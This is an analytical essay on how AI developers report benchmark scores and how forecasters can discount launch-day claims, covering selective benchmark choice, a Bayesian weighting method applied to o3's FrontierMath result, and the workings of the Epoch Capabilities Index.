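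The footnotes to OpenAI's Astra table show that a single column can mix scores produced in different ways. For BenchCAD, a design benchmark, Claude's scores reflect three changes Anthropic made to the test. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. On a health benchmark, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used an answer from Claude Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused a question. Two scores in the Fable 5 column belong to Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

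Some of these choices help Anthropic. For example, a Fable model that refused to write attacks would score close to zero on ExploitGym, so using Mythos measures ability more fairly. OpenAI disclosed all of these choices, but a reader could still mistake the column for results from one model tested in one way.

The accuracy of rivals' scores matters most when the lead is small. The Chinese company Z.ai reported 84.5% for its GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Noahpinion, Z.ai drew a lot of attention with this result, which nobody had independently verified. An error of less than one point in the Mythos score could reverse the order.

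### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A launch table can mislead even if outsiders can reproduce every number in it. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but their scores differ by chance on each of 20 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one company shows only the eight results that most favor its model, that model will appear to lead by about 4.6 points on average. Rerunning those eight benchmarks would confirm the lead, because the error comes from omitting the other 12.

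V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. Live in the Future reports that V4 was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, put the lag at eight months.

The newsletter's conclusion that self-reported benchmarks inflate Chinese parity by a factor of four is based on a single model, which can't support a general rule. Part of the six-month difference may also come from contamination or harnesses rather than the choice of benchmarks. The government's set included its own software test and semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which practising with public questions helps a model little.

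OpenAI's launch of Astra in September 2026 was a milder case, with a fairly complete results table but a selective summary. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". In the company's table, Astra came first in three of six coding rows, one of them an internal test, and narrowly trailed a Claude model in the other three. OpenAI left the cell for Claude Fable 5.1 blank in one of those three, the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the same day, put Fable 5.1 in the lead with 70 points and Astra at 67.

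OpenAI may not have had that result in time, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days earlier. It did have Fable 5.1's score on the main Artificial Analysis index, and published it even though Astra scored lower. But the broader outside evidence goes against the claim about software engineering. Lee reports scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index.

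The choice of axis can have a similar effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it plotted scores against cost. thezvi calls the charts "somewhat selected" and notes that some showed only OpenAI's models. On most of the others, the Claude models' top scores were about as high as OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at much lower cost. The first chart on the page was the most extreme, apparently because it included Claude Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting. Fable led the Artificial Analysis index at that setting and tied with Astra at 62 one setting lower.

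Developers may omit a benchmark score for reasons other than hiding a poor result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best models score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer helps distinguish between them. Developers may also skip a test because of its cost.

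*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for a systematic effect of such choices. It estimated each model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published a score and once from ten on which no leading company had. If companies trained for the benchmarks they advertise, or published only favorable scores, models should look better on the first set. The difference was not statistically significant.

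That is mildly reassuring about training for popular tests, but it is a weak check on whether companies choose which benchmarks to show based on their results. A benchmark counted as advertised for every model once any company had used it. If DeepSeek shows a benchmark on which it does well and OpenAI leaves it out, the benchmark counts as advertised for both, and the good and bad results largely cancel. A better test would compare, for each launch, the benchmarks the company showed with those it had shown for its previous model and then dropped.

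## Turning a launch-day score into a forecast

A forecaster who needs an answer on launch day can't wait for independent evaluations. She can use a standard statistical method to combine the developer's score, her rough idea of how such scores go wrong, and what she believed the day before.

### A measurement model

reported score = capability under ordinary conditions + bias from the developer's choices + noise

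Capability under ordinary conditions is the average score an outside evaluator would get from the version that customers can use. The bias is the combined effect of the developer's choices, such as extra test-time compute, a tuned variant or a favourable harness. Noise comes from chance in the selection of questions and randomness in the model's outputs. The online essay *A benchmark is a sensor* similarly describes benchmarks as instruments that are sensitive to capability near their difficulty and much less sensitive at other difficulty levels.

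Suppose that before the launch she expects a score of m, and that her uncertainty has variance V (the square of the standard deviation). She also expects a bias of b. The report has variance S, which includes the noise and her uncertainty about the size of the bias. After subtracting b from the reported score R, she should move some fraction w of the way from her old estimate to the corrected report:

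new estimate = m + w × (R − b − m)

If w is too small, she keeps too much of her prior error, and if it is too large, she takes on too much of the report's error. When the two errors are independent,

mean squared error = (1 − w)² × V + w² × S

This is smallest when

w = V / (V + S) = prior variance / (prior variance + report variance)

So a report as uncertain as her prior gets a weight of one half. A bigger benchmark reduces the sampling noise, but not her uncertainty about the bias, which is often the larger part of S. On 180 problems, the sampling error of o3's 25% on FrontierMath was 3.2 points. Ten times as many problems would have cut it to 1 point but left her just as uncertain about the compute and the harness. She can't estimate S for companies' figures on how much of their own research their models do, because there are no comparable outside results.

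### Hearing o3's 25% in December 2024

Suppose she wants to predict what Epoch AI will measure once customers can use o3. She needs these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 7% | earlier models scored under 2%, and o3's release was some months off |
| Prior standard deviation | 7 points | a new kind of model could do much better than the old ones |
| Expected bias | 5 points | SPAR's average gap between company and outside scores |
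| Report standard deviation | 11 points | the spread of individual gaps that SPAR's results imply |

She must also assume that both errors follow a bell curve and that the report's error is independent of o3's true ability. The prior is roughly in line with what people expected at the time. An early copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, on a site that pools people's forecasts, shows five forecasters expecting a best score of 14% at the end of 2025. With these values,

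w = 49 / (49 + 121) ≈ 0.29

new estimate = 7 + 0.29 × (25 − 5 − 7) ≈ 10.7%

Epoch later measured about 10%. The method doesn't deserve much credit for coming so close, because SPAR published its figures in 2026 and anyone choosing a prior today knows how the story ended. The weight is also sensitive to the report's standard deviation. Changing only that assumption gives:

| Report standard deviation | Weight | New estimate |
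|---|---|---|
| 3.2 points (sampling error only) | 0.83 | 17.8% |
| 6 points | 0.58 | 14.5% |
| 11 points | 0.29 | 10.7% |
| 20 points | 0.11 | 8.4% |

A forecaster who considers only sampling error ends up almost 8 points too high, even after subtracting the expected bias.

The bell curve is probably the weakest assumption, because the median gap in ordinary cases is under a point, but a few gaps are 15 points or more. Suppose that 85% of claims have an expected bias of 1 point with a standard deviation of 3, and the other 15% have an expected bias of 15 with a standard deviation of 6. A score of 25% is so far from her prior of 7% that it is also evidence of an unusual setup, and the chance that the claim is inflated rises from 15% to 63%. Her average estimate is about 13%, but she should think of o3 as either near 9%, if the claim is inflated, or near 21%, if it isn't.

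She could have made a better forecast by using the lower score on OpenAI's chart, about 10%. If she assumes that score has no expected bias and a standard deviation of 4 points, its weight is 0.75 and her estimate is 9.3%.

For a question about what a laboratory could do with a very large budget, she should not subtract the effect of extra compute.

### Converting points into months

A score gap is easier to interpret as a delay:

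delay in years = score gap / benchmark's gain per year

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, or about 36 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. At this rate, the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 equals five months of progress. The first public model to score clearly above 25% in Epoch's tests came a little sooner, three and a half months after o3's release.

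The rate can change a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Anthropic released the two models six and a half months apart. At that pace, a gain of 15 points takes little more than a month, although Epoch's corrections to the benchmark may account for some of the rise.

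A five-month difference can matter a lot when the question has a fixed deadline, such as whether a public model will reach 50% within 11 months. At 3 points a month, a model starting from 25% reaches 50% in 8.3 months, and one starting from 10% takes 13.3 months. If the arrival date has a standard deviation of three months, the probability of meeting the deadline is 81% from the higher starting score and 22% from the lower one, so using the wrong score would put the forecast off by 59 percentage points.

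If she expects a milestone in ten years, with a standard deviation of five years, a five-month delay lowers the probability that it arrives within ten years from 50% to 47%. Few people could justify choosing one of those figures over the other. An inflated score does more damage to a long-range forecast if she treats it as a sign that progress has sped up. A constant bias of 5 points raises the whole trend line without making it steeper, so the slope is wrong only if the bias changes over time.

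### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark also runs out of room as scores approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes it, each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. On ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, it needs about 35.

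Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known scores. Epoch can still compare two models with no test in common if other models' scores link their tests. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment.

The index also helps convert score gaps into time. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At this rate, the frontier takes about 11 months to rise from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Near 50%, a gap of 15 percentage points corresponds to about two and a half months on ARC-AGI but more than six months on WeirdML.

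One inflated score has little effect on the index. Suppose a model scores about 50% on each of ten benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.14. Near the middle of the curve, one index point corresponds to 0.14/4, or 3.5 percentage points. A score that is 15 percentage points too high would overstate the model's capability by 4.3 index points if it were the only score. Averaged with nine accurate scores, it adds only 0.4 points, or about 11 days of progress. If the model had four scores instead of ten, the error would be 1.1 points, or four weeks.

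The benchmarks don't really count equally. Epoch estimates a noise level σ for each, and under its formulas the information that a score carries about capability is roughly proportional to

α² × p × (1 − p) / σ²

where p is the expected score. A result of 97.6%, like Astra's on FrontierMath Tier 4, would carry about a tenth of the weight of a 50% result on an equally steep and noisy benchmark. That is a useful protection against spectacular launch claims, since many of them are close to 100%.

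If every developer inflates its score on the same benchmark by a similar amount, the benchmark mostly comes out as easier in the fit, and no model gains much. But averaging can't remove an error that raises all of one model's scores. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too high for models whose developers optimise for benchmarks, and finds some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

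### Developers' scores inside the index

The index uses some scores that developers reported themselves. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists developer-reported scores for 14 of the 50 or more benchmarks. Epoch runs the rest itself or takes their scores from outside leaderboards. Most of the 14 are old, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and today's best models score too high on them for the results to tell the models apart. Developers' scores therefore matter mostly for models from 2023 and 2024. They could distort a long historical trend, but they have little influence on whether Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 leads.

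Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, is a newer test in the same group. The groups aren't fully separate either, since the outside leaderboards include GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI created.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their better results, so it adds scores from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether they are good or bad. This works best for models that many outsiders have tested. A model has few such scores on launch day, so its first index value deserves less trust than a later one. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index, and members of its safety team helped write the paper, but Epoch AI's *Overview* states that Epoch has full rights over the index.

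### What the index made of Astra

Astra scored 166 on the index, 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI. Epoch had fitted its trend line to record-setting models up to June 2026, and the line gives 165.3 for 3 September. Astra was 0.7 points above the trend line, or less than three weeks ahead of it.

The index may understate Astra's capability a little, because a benchmark that a model has nearly solved can't show how much more the model could do. The 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on that date is also wide, running from 162 to 171, so Astra could have been several months ahead or behind without breaking the trend. Still, the broader evidence would not have supported a forecaster who shortened her timeline by years because of the launch table.

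An error in Astra's score would hardly change the trend. Epoch's line is fitted to 13 record-setting models. If they were evenly spaced in time, a score 3 points too high for the last one would raise the slope from 14 to about 14.7 points a year. The forecast date for a milestone five years away would then move about three months earlier.

The breakdown by field is more informative for specific questions. Astra's mathematics score of 170 means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 170. At 14 points a year, its mathematics is more than three months ahead of its general level, while its software engineering, at 164, is almost two months behind. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the opposite pattern in most generations of Claude. A single number hides such differences, and *A four-axis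 Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* is an attempt to capture them by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one.

Two indices can also disagree about the same launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra and Sol almost equally on its index but found large gains on some of the component tests. Astra's hallucination rate on one of them fell from 92% to 51%, and Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows, compared with 60% for Sol.

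Small errors matter most for questions about which model will lead on a given date. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Seven weeks of progress is less than 2 index points, but Sol's 90% interval in Epoch's September data was almost 6 points wide.

### What counts when a question resolves

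Some forecasting questions resolve on the highest score that anyone reports. For these questions, a forecaster is predicting the reported score, so she should not correct for its bias. She should even raise her forecast to allow for luck, since the highest of many reported scores tends to benefit from it.

AI Digest, which runs yearly surveys of AI forecasts, used a rule of this kind. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that its 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The organisers then listed 24% as the current best FrontierMath score, accepting the company's claim about a model that no customer could use.

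The survey for 2026 has a similar rule. Its question on FrontierMath Tier 4, as copied in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, resolves to the "highest reported accuracy" at the end of the year. An AI system must operate within realistic deployment constraints and have no unfair advantage over the people whose results set the human baseline. The rule also allows an updated version of the benchmark with comparable difficulty, which became relevant when Epoch corrected the problems in June.

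Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, and anyone can write a question. The rules therefore vary:

| Question | What counts |
|---|---|
| Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025* | the highest public score, if AI experts roughly agree on it and it covers the standard benchmark |
| Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* | a single attempt, with anything allowed except training on the test |

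*Top FrontierMath score in 2025* required scores to cover the whole benchmark. That rule could have excluded a claim like OpenAI's for o3, which may have used only 180 problems. In another market, on Manifold, the creator still hadn't decided as of 6 November 2025 whether to use Epoch's own test, which had a weaker harness, or the highest reported score, so people were betting without knowing whose result would count.

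Metaculus also hosted the FrontierMath question from the 2025 survey. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, works with AI Digest on the surveys. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites predictions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on productivity. Companies have less room to choose the setup behind a revenue figure than behind a benchmark score, though they still report revenue themselves.

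The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a long-running panel of AI experts. For some questions, it describes several scenarios and asks the panel to predict how experts will later vote on which one came closest to what happened. This avoids tying the result to a single score, but the judges may have formed their opinions partly from launch claims. The predicted vote shares are also easy to mistake for probabilities. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote usually has a much better than 55% chance of winning. The institute changed the wording of its report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had presented vote shares as probabilities.

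A question that depends on a company's categories can also become unanswerable if the company drops them. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April.

### Discounting claims and underestimating progress

Some people argue that forecasters should discount launch claims heavily. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* makes this case for mathematics, and Epoch's lower scores for o3 and o3-mini support it. Others reply that people who doubt AI claims have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, so discounting the claims further would make their forecasts worse.

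The resolved benchmark questions from the 2025 survey give both sides something:

| Benchmark | Best score known to early respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

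Forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The RE-Bench forecast was accurate, but the result it was checked against comes from one model on five of the seven tasks. The respondents were also unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the results don't show how sceptics would have done.

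The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath combines two opposite errors. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's 24% was higher than the median forecast made before the announcement, so that median was at least 16 points below the final result. If the 40% in the table is the median of all the forecasts, the median of those made after the announcement must have been 40% or more, because a combined median lies between the medians of the two groups.

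Other forecasts suggest that many people reacted too strongly to o3. Metaculus' forecast was 14% when five people had answered, presumably before the announcement. A later copy, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), shows a median of 65.7% from 15 people. By the time 22 people had answered, the estimate was 42.4%. The actual result was 40.7%, so the rise from 14% to 65.7% should have been about half as large, or (40.7 − 14) / (65.7 − 14) of its size. These groups were tiny and their members changed, so the calculation only roughly illustrates what partial weight means.

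Traders on Manifold made both mistakes on the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*. They first believed the claim too much, giving a 59% chance in February 2025 to a score of 50% or more. By October, after Epoch's lower results, they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%, which allowed too little for progress in the last months of the year.

An older Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, supports the sceptics. The community expected a score of 76.3% on this set of competition-style mathematics problems, but the result was 69.6%.

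Longer forecasts support the other camp more clearly. Before the o3 announcement, traders in Manifold's market on when an AI would reach 80% on FrontierMath gave only a 20% chance to its happening by the end of 2026, and their median year was 2028. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder. Epoch measured this itself with its standard harness, so an inflated company claim can't be the reason that the market was too slow. (Epoch had corrected the benchmark by then, which may have helped somewhat.)

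The forecasts for Tier 4 in 2026 were also far too low. In a copy of Manifold's question, traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, a level Astra passed in September. They gave a 13% chance to any score above 80%, and Fable 5 scored 88% in June.

Doubting a company's motives does not reliably improve a forecast. Epoch AI found that many respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected fast progress because companies optimise for that benchmark, and the median forecast was too high. Epoch's index also relies on developers' scores for Cybench, so favourable test setups could still explain part of the gap between forecasts and results on that test.

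Respondents most clearly underestimated revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. However, respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did. A general rule of raising every forecast would therefore have failed too.

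The two camps are mostly arguing about different quantities. Discounting a launch claim lowers the estimate of what a model can do now, while the large underestimates were about how fast later models would improve. In the o3 case, a forecaster who put the released model at 10% and expected later models to reach 40% by the end of the year would have been right about both. She would have been wrong to treat the doubtful 25% as a reason to expect slow progress.

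No resolved survey has directly tested whether forecasters discount companies' claims too much, because the surveys collect one number per benchmark. AI Digest could test this by asking each respondent to predict both the highest score anyone reports and the highest score from an outside test of a public model. The difference between the two predictions would measure the respondent's discount, and comparing it with the actual difference would show whether the discount was too large.
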